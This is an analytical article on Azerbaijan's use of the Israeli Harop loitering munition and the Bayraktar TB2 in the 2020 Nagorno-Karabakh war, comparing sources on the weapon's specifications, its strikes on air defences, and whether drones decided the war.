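# The Harop in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war and the debate over drones and autonomous weapons

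## What is the Harop, and why did Azerbaijan have it?

The Harop is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it and explodes. Azerbaijan used it in the autumn of 2020 in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Its opponents were the troops of Armenia and of the self-declared Republic of Artsakh, together called "Armenian forces" here. Azerbaijan won, and its videos of drones hitting tanks and air defences persuaded many analysts that cheap unmanned aircraft had changed warfare. The war also interested campaigners and researchers who worry about weapons that choose their own targets. Whether either group was right depends partly on what the Harop can do, who controls it and how many Azerbaijan owned.

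### The war in outline

Nagorno-Karabakh is a region in the South Caucasus that other states recognise as part of Azerbaijan, but most of its inhabitants were Armenian. It was an autonomous region of Soviet Azerbaijan until February 1988, when its parliament asked to join Soviet Armenia instead. Azerbaijan refused, ethnic violence followed, and by early 1992 there was open war. The fighting drove some 725,000 Azerbaijanis and between 300,000 and 500,000 Armenians from their homes. When it stopped in 1994, Armenian forces held most of the region and land in seven surrounding districts. Mediators tried for the next quarter of a century to negotiate a settlement, without success.

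On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked along the old ceasefire line. When its advance in the mountainous north stalled, it shifted its main effort to the flatter, less populated south. Three ceasefires collapsed. After Azerbaijani troops took Shusha, the region's second city, Russia brokered a truce that took effect on 10 November. The Armenian side gave up a lot of territory, and about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in along the Lachin corridor, the road between Armenia and what was left of Artsakh. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the arms trade, estimates that about 5,700 people died, but the two governments' counts of dead soldiers total more than 6,700. Azerbaijan took the rest of the territory in 2023.

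### From canister to impact

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and first showed it in public at an Indian air show in 2009. It is a small aircraft, 2.5 metres long, with a folding wing 3 metres across and a propeller at the back, according to the trade magazine FlightGlobal. The crew fires it from a canister on a truck or ship. A solid-fuel rocket launches it and drops away, then a small rotary engine takes over, according to Fenix Insight's *Harop*, an entry in a commercial munitions database.

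*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reproduces the manufacturer's account, which is the main source for what happens next. Before launch, the crew programs a waiting area into the Harop, which flies there without being steered and starts to circle. It sends back video from a daylight and infrared camera over a two-way data link. An operator at a ground station directs the Harop towards the place of interest, searches the video, selects a target and orders the attack. The Harop then tracks the target and dives into it on its own, and the warhead explodes on impact. If something changes on the ground, such as a civilian coming into view, the operator can call off the attack and use the same Harop for another attempt.

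According to Bode and Watts, a person can intervene at four points: choosing the waiting area, changing the flight path, inspecting the target before approving the strike, and aborting the strike.

The Harop differs from an ordinary guided missile because it can wait in the air for a target. Its crew can launch it knowing only an area where a target is likely to be, while a missile crew needs to know roughly where the target is before firing. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure, emphasises launching "without prior intelligence". This is useful against targets that move or hide, as sensible air defence crews do. IAI also lists tanks, command posts, supply depots and unmanned boats as suitable targets. The Harop can dive from any direction, at a shallow or steep angle.

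Published figures for the Harop differ. IAI's brochure gives its endurance but not its weight, range or warhead. Those details come from Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), a companion to their report; FlightGlobal; Fenix Insight; Mitzer and Oliemans, who write for Oryx, a website that documents military equipment from photographs and video; and *Loitering Munitions* by the technology writer Hambling.

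| Source | Weight | Warhead | Range | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAI | – | – | – | 9 hours |
| Watts and Bode | 135 kg | – | 200 km | 9 hours |
| FlightGlobal | – | 23 kg | – | 6 hours |
| Fenix Insight | – | 15.2 kg | 1,000 km | 6 hours |
| Mitzer and Oliemans | – | 23 kg | 1,000 km | – |
| Hambling | 135 kg | 15 kg | – | 6 hours |

The 200 km and 1,000 km range figures probably measure different things. An aircraft that covered only 200 km in nine hours would average 22 km/h, and no fixed-wing aircraft of this kind can fly that slowly. The 200 km is more likely the range of the radio link, since Bode and Watts give the same figure as the communication range of the Harpy, an older IAI weapon. The 1,000 km would then be the distance the Harop can fly on its fuel, which implies a plausible speed of 110 to 170 km/h. FlightGlobal also mentions a satellite link, which could let an operator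 control the Harop well beyond 200 km.

The difference hardly matters for this war. Shaan Shaikh and Wes Rumbaugh note in *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, a 2020 briefing for the Washington think tank CSIS, that both armies could already reach most targets in the region with rocket artillery. Azerbaijan's longest-range rockets flew about 200 km.

The other discrepancies are harder to explain. The six-hour endurance figure may describe an earlier model, or the nine-hour figure may be a sales claim. A 23 kg warhead is about 50% heavier than a 15 kg one, which must make some difference to the damage it does to a tank. Even the Harop's weight is a little doubtful, because FlightGlobal gives 135 kg for the Harpy, which it calls the smaller machine, while Watts and Bode give 114 kg.

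### Who picks the target

The Harpy is the Harop's predecessor, and much of the confusion about the Harop comes from mixing the two up. Some writers add to it by calling the Harop the "Harpy 2". IAI developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s for the suppression of enemy air defences, which means destroying or silencing the radars and missiles that threaten aircraft. The Harpy has a radio receiver but no camera. It steers towards the source of a radar's signal, a method called anti-radiation homing.

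The crew programs a Harpy with a waiting area and a set of radar frequencies. It flies to the area and circles until it detects a matching signal, then dives on the source without anyone having to approve that particular strike. If the radar's operators switch it off in time, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling. People still decide much of the attack, since they choose the area, the time and the kind of radar, but they don't choose the specific radar and may not know whether one is there.

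This makes the Harpy the standard example of an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human decision. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) advertises the weapon as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". Bode and Watts add that it is unclear whether any army has used a Harpy in that way.

As IAI sells it, the Harop has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each strike. Its brochure also uses the word "autonomous", one line above the phrase "man-in-the-loop attack". The two are compatible because only the flying is autonomous. Many weapons can reach a point on the map unaided without being called killer robots, and the debate over autonomous weapons is about the choice of target.

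Some analysts believe that the Harop can home in on radars without human help, a dispute that is part of the wider debate about autonomy. But IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller, newer weapon as the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar-homing sensor. This implies that the Harop has only a camera, though the claim comes from advertising. Watts and Bode say that they worked from open sources, never watched these weapons in use and do not know what rules their operators follow.

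Azerbaijan does not seem to have owned the Harpy in 2020. Watts and Bode list its users as Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and Mitzer and Oliemans leave it out of their inventory of Azerbaijani drones. The Harpy is the machine that best fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, but as far as anyone has documented, it was absent from the war.

The Bayraktar TB2 was also present in the war, but it is a different kind of weapon from the Harop, which is much closer to a projectile. The TB2 is a reusable Turkish drone that people on the ground control remotely. It watches the battlefield through high-definition cameras and finds targets for artillery and other weapons. It can also fire up to four small guided munitions of its own, carried under its wings, then fly home to be reloaded. Bode and Watts mark the distinction with a line from the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, that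 a drone is not a projectile but a machine for carrying projectiles.

The TB2 also has a human in the loop, so it differs little in autonomy from the Harop as advertised. But every Harop strike uses up a Harop, so an army with fifty of them can make at most fifty attacks. A handful of TB2s can keep attacking for as long as they survive and the munitions last.

### What Azerbaijan bought

SIPRI estimates that Azerbaijan acquired 50 Harops, with the first deliveries around 2015. Bode and Watts date the purchases to 2014–2016. Azerbaijan reportedly used up some of them before the 2020 war, in the border fighting of April 2016, including against a bus full of Armenian volunteers.

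Two smaller loitering munitions followed between 2016 and 2019. SIPRI's estimates for these are higher, at about 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. The Orbiter 1K, made by the Israeli firm Aeronautics, weighs 13 kg and can fly for up to two and a half hours with a 3 kg warhead. It is meant for use against people and unarmoured vehicles. The SkyStriker, made by Elbit Systems, weighs 35 kg and can fly for one to two hours with 5 or 10 kg of explosive. The Jerusalem Post, citing an Azerbaijani defence website, reported that Azerbaijan was the SkyStriker's first foreign customer. Both munitions have a range of about 100 km.

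Together that makes about 230 loitering munitions, of which the Harop was the largest and the scarcest. All of these numbers are uncertain. SIPRI warns that little is known about how many weapons Israel delivered, and Israel left all its major arms exports to Azerbaijan out of its reports to the United Nations register. Local production makes the count even less certain. According to Mitzer and Oliemans, a joint venture that Azerbaijan set up with Aeronautics in 2009 has assembled Orbiter 1Ks there, and Bode and Watts record local manufacture of the SkyStriker as well.

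The TB2s arrived last. SIPRI counts at least five, delivered shortly before the war, and CSIS cites reports that date the sale as late as June 2020. Although the TB2 became the most famous weapon of the war, Turkey provided only 2.9% of Azerbaijan's imports of major arms in the decade to 2020.

Armed drones were only part of Azerbaijan's fleet. Mitzer and Oliemans list many Israeli surveillance aircraft, including the Hermes 450 and 900 and the Heron TP, some of which can carry ground-scanning radar or equipment for intercepting signals. Azerbaijan had been preparing to fight with unmanned aircraft for years before the TB2 arrived. In the mid-2010s it opened an air base near Baku just for drones. It also converted old Soviet An-2 biplanes to fly without pilots, as bait for air defences.

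### Oil money and Israeli arms

Oil and gas revenue paid for Azerbaijan's Harops. CSIS credits two decades of energy sales with modernising the country's armed forces, including its drones. In 2020 Azerbaijan spent $2,238 million on its military and Armenia spent $634 million, according to SIPRI. Azerbaijan spent 5.4% of its national income and Armenia 4.9%, both about twice the world average, but Armenia's economy was only about a third the size. The gap in imported weapons was wider still, with Azerbaijan importing 8.2 times Armenia's volume between 2011 and 2020.

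Russia was the largest arms supplier to both countries over that decade, providing 94% of Armenia's major arms imports and 60% of Azerbaijan's. But Azerbaijan shifted toward Israel, which supplied 27% of its imports over the whole decade and 69% in 2016–20, when most of the loitering munitions arrived. Money does not explain why Azerbaijan bought so much from Israel. The trade was important to Israel too, since Azerbaijan took 17% of its arms exports in those five years.

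President Ilham Aliyev said in 2016 that Azerbaijan had spent $5 billion on Israeli military equipment. That total surely covers more than one year, since it is more than double the country's entire military budget for 2020. SIPRI reports the figure without tying it to a single year, while the Middle East Institute treats it as spending in 2016 alone.

Revenue on this scale may have been motive enough for Israel. SIPRI mentions two other motives as speculation, Israel's dependence on Azerbaijani oil and the two governments' shared view of Iran as a threat. Israel also faced little legal obstacle. Since 1992 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has asked its participating states not to arm the forces fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, but compliance is voluntary and Israel is not a participating state. Russia, Belarus and Turkey are, but sold arms to Azerbaijan anyway. SIPRI's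 researchers suspect that the resulting imbalance made it easier for Azerbaijan's leaders, who had talked of using force well before 2020, to choose war over diplomacy.

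## How were the Harop and the TB2 used against air defences and armour?

Azerbaijan's drones attacked the air defences first. TB2s targeted the short-range systems near the front, while Harops mostly targeted the larger missile sites further back. As the defences thinned, the drones turned to artillery, reserves, armour and supply trucks. Most analysts accept that outline, but the details are harder to establish because nearly all the footage came from one side and both sides published unreliable figures.

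### The first days

On the morning of 27 September an Azerbaijani column near Horadiz, in the south-east, ran into mines and anti-tank missiles. A TB2 was covering the attack but gave no help because its operators were destroying three Strela-10 anti-aircraft vehicles 8 km to the north, according to Grasser in *RETEX*, a study published by the French military research institute IRSEM. Grasser blames poor coordination between air and ground. The episode also suggests that the drone crews had orders to put air defences first.

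Accounts differ on how much they destroyed that morning. *Burya na Kavkaze* (*Storm in the Caucasus*), a book from the Moscow think tank CAST, estimates that Artsakh lost 60% of its air defences and 40% of its artillery in the first 30 to 40 minutes, according to a review by Lee (2022). A former Armenian commander, quoted in The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*, put the losses at 50% and 40% for the whole morning.

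Azerbaijan claimed less at the time. Its first-day statement, carried in Defence Blog's *Azerbaijani army says it struck Armenian tanks and combat vehicles in Nagorno-Karabakh*, mentioned 12 Osas, another short-range system. According to Grasser, about forty Osas were along the front, so 12 would be under a third. Kofman and Nersisyan (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War, Two Weeks In*, counted only 13 Osas and Strela-10s destroyed in the first three days. Governments rarely understate their successes in a war, so 60% is probably too high, unless it includes equipment that was only damaged.

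Kofman and Nersisyan also doubted that Azerbaijan had campaigned systematically against the air defences. They thought it had improvised its drone campaign after its ground attacks stalled. Later evidence suggests more planning. Grasser writes that Azerbaijan struck Osa sites it had located before the war, and that some of its Su-25 pilots had been practising attacks on short-range air defences since 2019.

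Armenian armour took its heaviest losses when it moved. On the fourth day Armenian forces launched their largest counteroffensive, which brought tanks and guns into the open, where drones could see them. TB2s and loitering munitions attacked them directly, and other drones marked them for artillery. By mid-October Kofman and Nersisyan had counted 84 lost tanks.

### From the missile sites to the supply roads

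For the first ten days or so, the TB2s seem to have stayed out of central Karabakh. A Kub battery and a long-range S-300 battery south of Stepanakert, Artsakh's capital, still covered the area. Grasser reports that Harops knocked out both between 6 and 8 October. Armenian commanders had used the TB2s' absence to gather troops for a counterattack on Azerbaijan's supply routes in the south. The counterattack failed, and by 10 October they had abandoned their positions at Horadiz.

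According to Grasser, Harops then hit S-300 sites at Stepanakert on 9 October, at Kakhnut on 15 October and at Goris. The last two were in Armenia itself. Azerbaijan used only a few Harops each time. The Stepanakert strike disabled the site and killed some of its specialists. At Kakhnut, the Harops hit only unmanned equipment, and the battery could still technically operate.

Azerbaijan attacked another battery, in Armenia's southern province of Syunik, around 17 October without using Harops. A TB2, probably unarmed, filmed long-range guided rockets hitting the site. T-Intelligence's *Azerbaijan adds Armenian S-300 to kill list* (2020) located the site from the footage and suggested that the blast came from a LORA, an Israeli ballistic missile. According to Grasser, every fixed missile site covering Karabakh was out of service by 19 October.

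Azerbaijan's drones often operated well behind the front. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* reports that Azerbaijan's losses were mostly among the troops leading its attacks, whereas Armenian losses extended back through assembly areas, command posts and supply lines. As a result, Armenian units that fought well at close range ran short of reinforcements and supplies.

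Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, found the same emphasis in the photographs and videos, where artillery made up 38% of the targets that drones visibly destroyed, trucks 28%, and tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles 22%. Grasser's tally for the battle of Shusha, from 18 October to 9 November, lists 31 artillery pieces and only five T-72 tanks.

TB2 crews could also pick targets as they appeared. On 26 October an operator was following a column of Armenian trucks when an off-road vehicle overtook it at high speed. The operator fired on the vehicle, and Jalal Harutyunyan, Artsakh's defence minister, climbed out of the burning wreck. Grasser concludes from the video that the operator chose the car on the spot.

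### Why the air defences failed

The Osa and the Strela-10 lacked the range to counter the TB2. An Osa's missile flies about 9 km, but Hecht points out that its effective range is shorter against something as small as a TB2. Estimates of the TB2's firing range run from 8 to 10 km. CSIS adds that TB2s also flew too high for these systems. A TB2 crew could therefore find, watch and destroy an Osa from outside its reach. Osa crews used optical sights to shoot down some drones, according to Kofman and Nersisyan, but Leonid Nersisyan and Mark Cazalet say in the CAST book that Azerbaijani jamming often stopped the Osas from working properly.

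A Harop has to fly right up to its target, so short-range defences had a better chance against it. After a skirmish in July 2020, an Armenian major-general boasted that his army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli strike drones in a few days. Hecht suggests that the defences may have been able to cope with loitering munitions, and that they failed later because the TB2 had arrived. Alternatively, he suggests, Azerbaijan may have used its loitering munitions sparingly, and the Armenians became overconfident after shooting a few down.

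The Kub, the Krug and the S-300 had ample range, at roughly 24, 50 and 75 km, but were designed for larger and faster aircraft. Hecht says that they could not detect drones. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), however, write in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that Armenia's S-300s belonged to a family that entered service in 1978 but had been upgraded, which gave them a limited ability against small, low-flying targets.

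Grasser thinks the S-300's radars gave it a solid chance of hitting a TB2. The TB2s' absence from central Karabakh before 6 October suggests that Azerbaijani commanders did not want to test this. They had another reason to destroy the S-300s, which were a much clearer threat to their piloted aircraft.

The Tor was the only system suited to countering drones, and Armenia had very few. Hecht, the CAST book and the former commander give six, while Grasser mentions four, delivered in December 2019. Commanders first held them in reserve, then sent them out individually, so no Tor protected another. Near the end of the war, a drone watched one from a safe distance until the Tor folded its antenna and drove into a garage, where it could not defend itself. Hecht says several loitering munitions then hit it. CAST reports four Tors lost, and Oryx documented two losses.

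Some accounts also credit the Buk, a medium-range system, with shooting down drones late in the war. Nersisyan and Cazalet aren't sure that Armenia owned any. Their sources said that Russia had let Armenia repaint some Russian Buks and show them in a parade, but a senior Artsakh official said that Armenia had six, five of which didn't work.

Poor coordination made these problems worse. Calcara and colleagues note that the radars and launchers shared little data, so when one crew detected a drone, another might be unable to fire at it. Mountains also blocked the radars' view. According to CAST's sources, Armenian forces shot down five of their own aircraft. Armenpress' *"Scrap metal": Pashinyan on Armenia's air defense system during the 44-day war* reports that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan later called the whole system "scrap metal", though he was answering a former president and had a strong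 motive to blame his predecessors.

Better camouflage might have helped a little. Grasser saw no camouflage or protective walls in images of the S-300 sites. But Hecht points to videos in which drones found equipment under nets and among trees, and much of the ground offered no cover. Armenia put out dummy Osas realistic enough to fool some drone operators, but Oryx (2021) judges that there were far too few to matter.

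Jamming worked better for a while. CSIS reports that Pole-21, a Russian electronic warfare system, disrupted Azerbaijan's drones for four days, but does not explain why the effect ended. An Armenian general also said that a Russian system had been used successfully for several days. Hecht notes that the general never made clear whether it brought drones down or only made them harder to use.

### The biplane decoys

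The best-known story of the air campaign, about how Azerbaijan found the S-300s, comes from *Azerbaijan-Armenia conflict*, Soylu's 2021 report for the news site Middle East Eye. Its source was one unnamed senior official with second-hand knowledge of the drone campaign.

According to the official, Armenian crews had hidden the S-300s well and Azerbaijan struggled to find them. Its engineers fitted An-2 biplanes, which cost at most $100,000 each, with remote-control kits in place of pilots. The biplanes looked like military drones on Armenian radar. The S-300 crews activated their systems, which gave away their positions, and Harops struck.

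There is good evidence that Azerbaijan sent An-2s on one-way flights. On 1 October Armenia's military spokeswoman announced that its forces had shot one down and that no pilot had ejected, and the ministry released a video. Fogel and Mathewson (2021) cite researchers who documented at least 11 destroyed An-2s. Some wrecks contained large unexploded bombs, which gave Armenian crews a reason to fire even if they suspected a trick.

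The satellite evidence is weaker than it looks. Soylu mentions an image of 50 An-2s that Azerbaijan had moved to Yevlakh airport, but Scramble's *Azerbaijani "unmanned" An-2 biplanes* notes that observers had already seen An-2s there in June 2018 and that the border service bases a squadron of them at the airport. The drop in numbers is stronger evidence. Analysts counted 61 on 28 August and 26 on 3 October, so 35 had left.

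Grasser writes that the biplanes drew fire from short-range systems on two occasions, eight days apart. He describes the Harop attacks on the S-300s separately, and none of this evidence connects the biplanes to those attacks. He also describes the S-300 sites as fixed and uncamouflaged. If so, Azerbaijan had little need for decoys to find them.

It is also unclear whether radar signals gave the defenders away. Grasser writes that Azerbaijan was not known to own the equipment for tracking these signals, although some of the surveillance drones listed by Mitzer and Oliemans can carry it. He suggests that the crews may instead have revealed their positions by firing, because the EL/M-2084, an Israeli radar that Azerbaijan used to locate enemy artillery, can also trace a missile back to its launcher.

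Many of the An-2s may not have been remotely controlled, although they are usually described as converted drones. Scramble relays a Russian report that a pilot would take off, point the An-2 at Armenian positions, tie the controls in place with belts and parachute out. Fogel and Mathewson dismissed this in February 2021 for lack of credible reports. That October, Azerbaijan published a video of two pilots jumping from an An-2 during the war, according to *Fresh footage reveals Azerbaijan's tactic behind AN-2 deployment* (2021), from the Armenian news site PanARMENIAN. One video isn't enough to establish how every flight worked. The An-2s would have worked as bait with or without remote control.

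The An-2 biplane flights almost certainly happened, and they probably exposed some short-range defences. But the account in which an An-2 prompts an S-300 to activate and a Harop then destroys it still depends on Soylu's official.

### How many S-300s?

On 29 September, Azerbaijan's defence ministry warned that S-300s were on their way from Yerevan and that it would destroy them on arrival, according to Trend's *Azerbaijani Defense Ministry* (2020). AZERTAC's *Azerbaijan's Defense Ministry* reports that the next day the ministry claimed its first S-300 kill, made on 29 September at Shushakend, near Stepanakert. Asia Times reported that Azerbaijan credited a Harop with destroying an S-300 and that Armenia denied the loss. RUSI accepts that a Harop struck at Shushakend, but Grasser dates the first S-300 losses a week later. The ministry may have claimed the kill prematurely, or Harops may have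 attacked the same area twice.

Later counts vary widely. The last row of the table comes from Oryx (2020), which lists only losses with a photograph or video.

| Who | When | S-300 equipment destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan's defence ministry, in AZERTAC | 30 September | 1 system |
| Armenia, in Asia Times | Early in the war | Denied the claimed loss |
| President Aliyev, in Trend | During the war | 2 launchers |
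| President Aliyev, in CSIS | After the war | 7 launchers, 2 guidance stations, 1 radar |
| Azerbaijan's military, in Soylu | 2021 | 6 systems |
| Oryx | Running list | 5 launchers, 7 radars, 1 unidentified component |

The figures are hard to compare partly because "system" can mean a battery or a single launcher. An S-300 battery consists of several launchers and their radars, and Grasser says Armenia had six batteries in total. If "six systems" means batteries, the claim is that Azerbaijan destroyed all of them, which is more than Aliyev claimed. If it means launchers, the figure falls between Aliyev's seven and Oryx's five.

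CSIS suspects that Aliyev's numbers were too high or that some of the equipment survived. The Kakhnut battery, for example, was damaged but still usable. However, Oryx has evidence of more radar losses than Aliyev listed under the S-300. Its count of seven radars includes four 36D6 search radars, three of them hit by loitering munitions. Armenia clearly lost S-300 equipment, regardless of what happened at Shushakend.

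The totals for all air defences are more doubtful. Azerbaijan claimed about 25 systems by 30 September and 61 by 7 October. On 9 October it cut the figure to 27, then slowly raised it to a final 73. Hecht, who traced these changes, notes that the ministry also reduced its claims for armour and artillery that evening. Those fell by only about 15%, while the air-defence figure fell by more than half. Azerbaijan never acknowledged a correction. The videos it released showed far fewer air-defence strikes than it claimed and left out the misses.

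### Which drone hit what?

Most of the strike videos came from TB2 cameras, but Hecht warns that some of them show attacks by loitering munitions. A Harop's camera is destroyed on impact, so only another aircraft, such as a TB2 circling nearby, can film the result. TB2 footage of an exploding launcher may therefore show a hit by the TB2's own missile, a Harop or, as in Syunik, a rocket fired from far away.

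Oryx tries to name the weapon behind each loss. Its entries for destroyed air-defence equipment break down as follows.

| Target | TB2 | Loitering munition | Weapon not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strela-10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Osa | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Kub | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tor | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S-300 launchers and component | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| S-300 radars | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Other radars | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The pattern supports Grasser's view that Azerbaijan saved its Harops for valuable targets and hardly used them at the front. Oryx attributes more than six times as many destroyed tanks to the TB2 as to loitering munitions. But "loitering munition" could mean a Harop, a SkyStriker or an Orbiter 1K. The Harop is the obvious candidate for an S-300 site because it has the largest warhead and the longest range, but that only makes it likely. Grasser's source for the Stepanakert strike is a blog. If Oryx's labels are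 right, Harops account for at most 18 of these losses, or 22 if they also caused all four in the last column.

A few writers also mention the radar-homing Harpy. Grasser lists it among Azerbaijan's drones, and Calcara and colleagues credit it with helping to destroy S-300s. Neither explains where Azerbaijan got it, and Calcara and colleagues omit it from their inventory of the country's loitering munitions.

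Armenian claims about Harops shot down are no easier to check. On 30 September officials said that three had flown over Stepanakert and that Artsakh's forces had downed two, according to Armenpress' *Artsakh downs Azeri Harop loitering munitions above Stepanakert*. By then they were claiming to have shot down 74 drones of all kinds. By the end of the war they claimed 264, more than all the loitering munitions that SIPRI thinks Azerbaijan had bought. One of Nersisyan and Cazalet's sources put the total at 180 aerial targets, including seven TB2s, but Lee knew of photographs of only two or possibly three lost TB2s.

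Calcara and colleagues give a lower count of eleven Harops, three SkyStrikers and one Orbiter 1K shot down. Eleven would be about a fifth of the Harops that Azerbaijan is thought to have bought. They cite Oryx's list, which is now marked as excluding loitering munitions, so the number may come from an earlier version. Wreckage is also weak evidence of a shoot-down, because a Harop that lost its data link or missed its target would leave debris too.

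## Did drones win the war?

Drones did more visible damage than any other weapon in the war, and Azerbaijan would probably have gained much less without them. But they did not win the war alone. Infantry took the ground, and about 3,000 Azerbaijanis died in the process. The drones also succeeded partly because Armenian air defences were weak. Analysts often confuse the question of whether drones won this war with the separate question of whether they have revolutionised warfare.

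### The case for the drones

Uzi Rubin, the founding director of Israel's missile defence organisation, made the boldest early claim. In *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, Rubin (2020) called the conflict the first in which unmanned aircraft "won a war from the air". He was surprised by how Azerbaijan won, but not that it won, since it was much larger and richer. In his account, drones destroyed the air defences, then the tanks, guns and supply trucks, until Armenian troops could no longer hold their fortified positions. Using Oryx's December 2020 list of documented losses, he counted 185 tanks lost out of an estimated 400.

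Rubin says that Azerbaijan advanced only about 20 km in the first week, against a stubborn defence. In his view this strengthens the argument, because soldiers who resisted that well must have lost for some reason other than poor fighting. He thinks they lost because their armour, artillery and supplies were destroyed from the air.

Newspapers made similar claims. Gulf News' *Azerbaijan's drones owned the battlefield in Nagorno-Karabakh* reprints a Washington Post report from 11 November 2020, the day after the truce. An extract in Energy Bulletin calls the war the clearest evidence yet that attack drones were transforming battlefields, and stresses that they offer air power at a fraction of the usual cost.

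John Antal (2021), in *European Security & Defence*, called the Nagorno-Karabakh war "the first war won primarily with unmanned systems". He wrote that drones, or artillery guided by drones, settled most engagements before the two sides' troops got close enough to fight. He compared the war's importance to that of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which led the US Army to rewrite its doctrine and design a new generation of equipment.

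But Antal's main numbers look wrong. He says videos confirm that drones destroyed as many as 185 tanks, 90 other armoured vehicles, 182 guns, 73 rocket launchers, 45 air defence systems and 450 other vehicles, a total of 1,025. Rubin gives almost the same figures for all confirmed Armenian losses, whatever caused them, so Antal seems to have credited the whole list to drones. Hecht, working from a later version of the list, could confirm only 563 drone kills, plus about 85 jeeps, vans and similar vehicles that he counted separately.

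The idea that drones won the war spread quickly. Military Strategy Magazine quotes the British MP Bob Seely as saying that cheap Turkish drones had "decimated" expensive Armenian armour. Calcara and colleagues cite a German defence institute which concluded that Germany's forces would "have hardly stood a chance" against an enemy with such drones. *The 44-Day War in Nagorno-Karabakh* (Erickson, 2021) describes drones as the most widely held explanation for Azerbaijan's victory.

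Azerbaijan's defence ministry encouraged this. According to Gulf News, it posted strike videos daily and big screens in Baku played them, though Hecht found 14 days without any new ones. There was far more footage of drone strikes than of anything else, because drones carry cameras and gun crews usually film nothing. Oryx documented the destruction of 91 Azerbaijani tanks and other armoured vehicles, and Hecht points out that Armenian forces had much less footage to prove their successes.

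Some of the ground footage was also misleading. Hecht says Azerbaijani teams apparently slipped behind Armenian lines, filmed themselves liberating a village and then left. Journalists who later visited "liberated" villages often found Armenian troops still there.

### What the numbers support

Hecht quotes Rubin's claim at the start of his article, then tests it against Oryx's list of losses documented by photograph or video and the total of destroyed Armenian equipment that President Aliyev announced after the war. The documented losses come to nearly 60% of Aliyev's total, and drones caused 75% of them. There is therefore visual proof that drones destroyed about 45% of the equipment Aliyev claimed.

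Those 563 drone kills average about 13 a day over the 44-day war. If drones also caused 75% of the losses that nobody photographed, the total rises to roughly 970, or 22 a day. Hecht doesn't consider either rate overwhelming.

The higher figure is probably too high. Drones film their own strikes, so the losses they caused are likely to be over-represented among those with photographs. The figure also relies on Aliyev's total, and his defence ministry had claimed far more than its videos showed. Piloted aircraft, which flew about 600 sorties, may have caused some of the unfilmed losses, but little is known about what they hit. Hecht, however, thinks that drones destroyed nearly all the trucks, filmed or not, because most of the trucks were so far behind the front.

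A daily average can also make the drones look less important than they were. A very large army could tolerate thirteen losses a day, but Armenian forces started with only about 400 tanks. The average also leaves out targets that drones found and artillery destroyed. CSIS considers this combination one of the main reasons for Azerbaijan's success, but nobody seems to have counted the targets destroyed this way. Nobody outside Azerbaijan knows how many attacks missed, so it's impossible to say how many Harops or guided munitions each kill required.

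Tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles made up only 22% of the filmed drone kills, about 124 vehicles, or fewer than three a day. Hecht concludes that most drone strikes hit artillery, reserves and supplies behind the front line. Azerbaijani soldiers still had to fight the troops in the trenches.

Azerbaijan suffered heavy losses. It admitted to at least 2,900 dead, compared with almost 4,000 Armenian dead and missing, and 1,245 of its soldiers were still in hospital three weeks after the truce. Rubin reasons that most or all of the Azerbaijani deaths happened in ground fighting, because Armenian forces had so little air power. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that drones had ground the Armenian army down "to the point of impotency" and let Azerbaijan's troops "roll in".

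Rubin could reply that Azerbaijan would have lost many more men without the drones. Hecht would agree. He thinks the drones were essential to the victory but nowhere near enough to win the war on their own, and that no one can calculate from the data how much they contributed.

### Have drones revolutionised warfare?

Supporters of the drone revolution thesis claim that, in war generally, drones favour the attacker, help weaker states against stronger ones and make close combat less necessary. Calcara and colleagues tested these ideas against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and rejected all three claims.

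Calcara and colleagues argue that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since at least the 1960s. Aircraft try to avoid radar, while air defence crews try to find them without revealing themselves. The side with better training, equipment and coordination usually wins. They call this the "modern system of force employment", borrowing from the political scientist Stephen Biddle's work on land warfare. In their view, drones have to survive in this contest like any other aircraft.

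#### Do they favour the attacker?

Calcara and colleagues point out that some of the drone models that did so well over Karabakh had already been shot down in Libya and Syria. They attribute the difference to Armenia's old, poorly coordinated air defences and Azerbaijan's greater skill. In the Syrian province of Idlib, Turkish drones were very effective in early 2020, partly because Turkey could locate Syrian soldiers through their phones. When the Syrians switched from mobile phones to paper messages, Turkey quickly lost its advantage.

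Their claim that Azerbaijan's advantage also faded late in the war is less convincing. They describe the Russian Pole-21 jammer as "very effective", but their source, CSIS, says it disrupted the drones for only four days. They also mention the Krasukha, another Russian jammer, at a base in Gyumri in north-western Armenia. According to press reports, it brought down nine TB2s. Rubin asks what TB2s would have been doing there, about 250 km from the fighting, and suspects that Russia was trying to repair the reputation of its weapons.

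Rubin suspects instead that the drones succeeded because Turkey's KORAL jamming system blinded Armenian radars. He thinks that the radars should have seen a TB2, since its 12-metre wingspan is wider than an F-16 fighter's, and notes that some radars were still turning when the drones struck. But a turning antenna doesn't prove that the crew saw nothing, because they may have seen a TB2 that was too high or too far away for their missiles. If Rubin is right about KORAL, jammers deserve some of the credit that he gives to drones.

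#### Do they help the weaker side?

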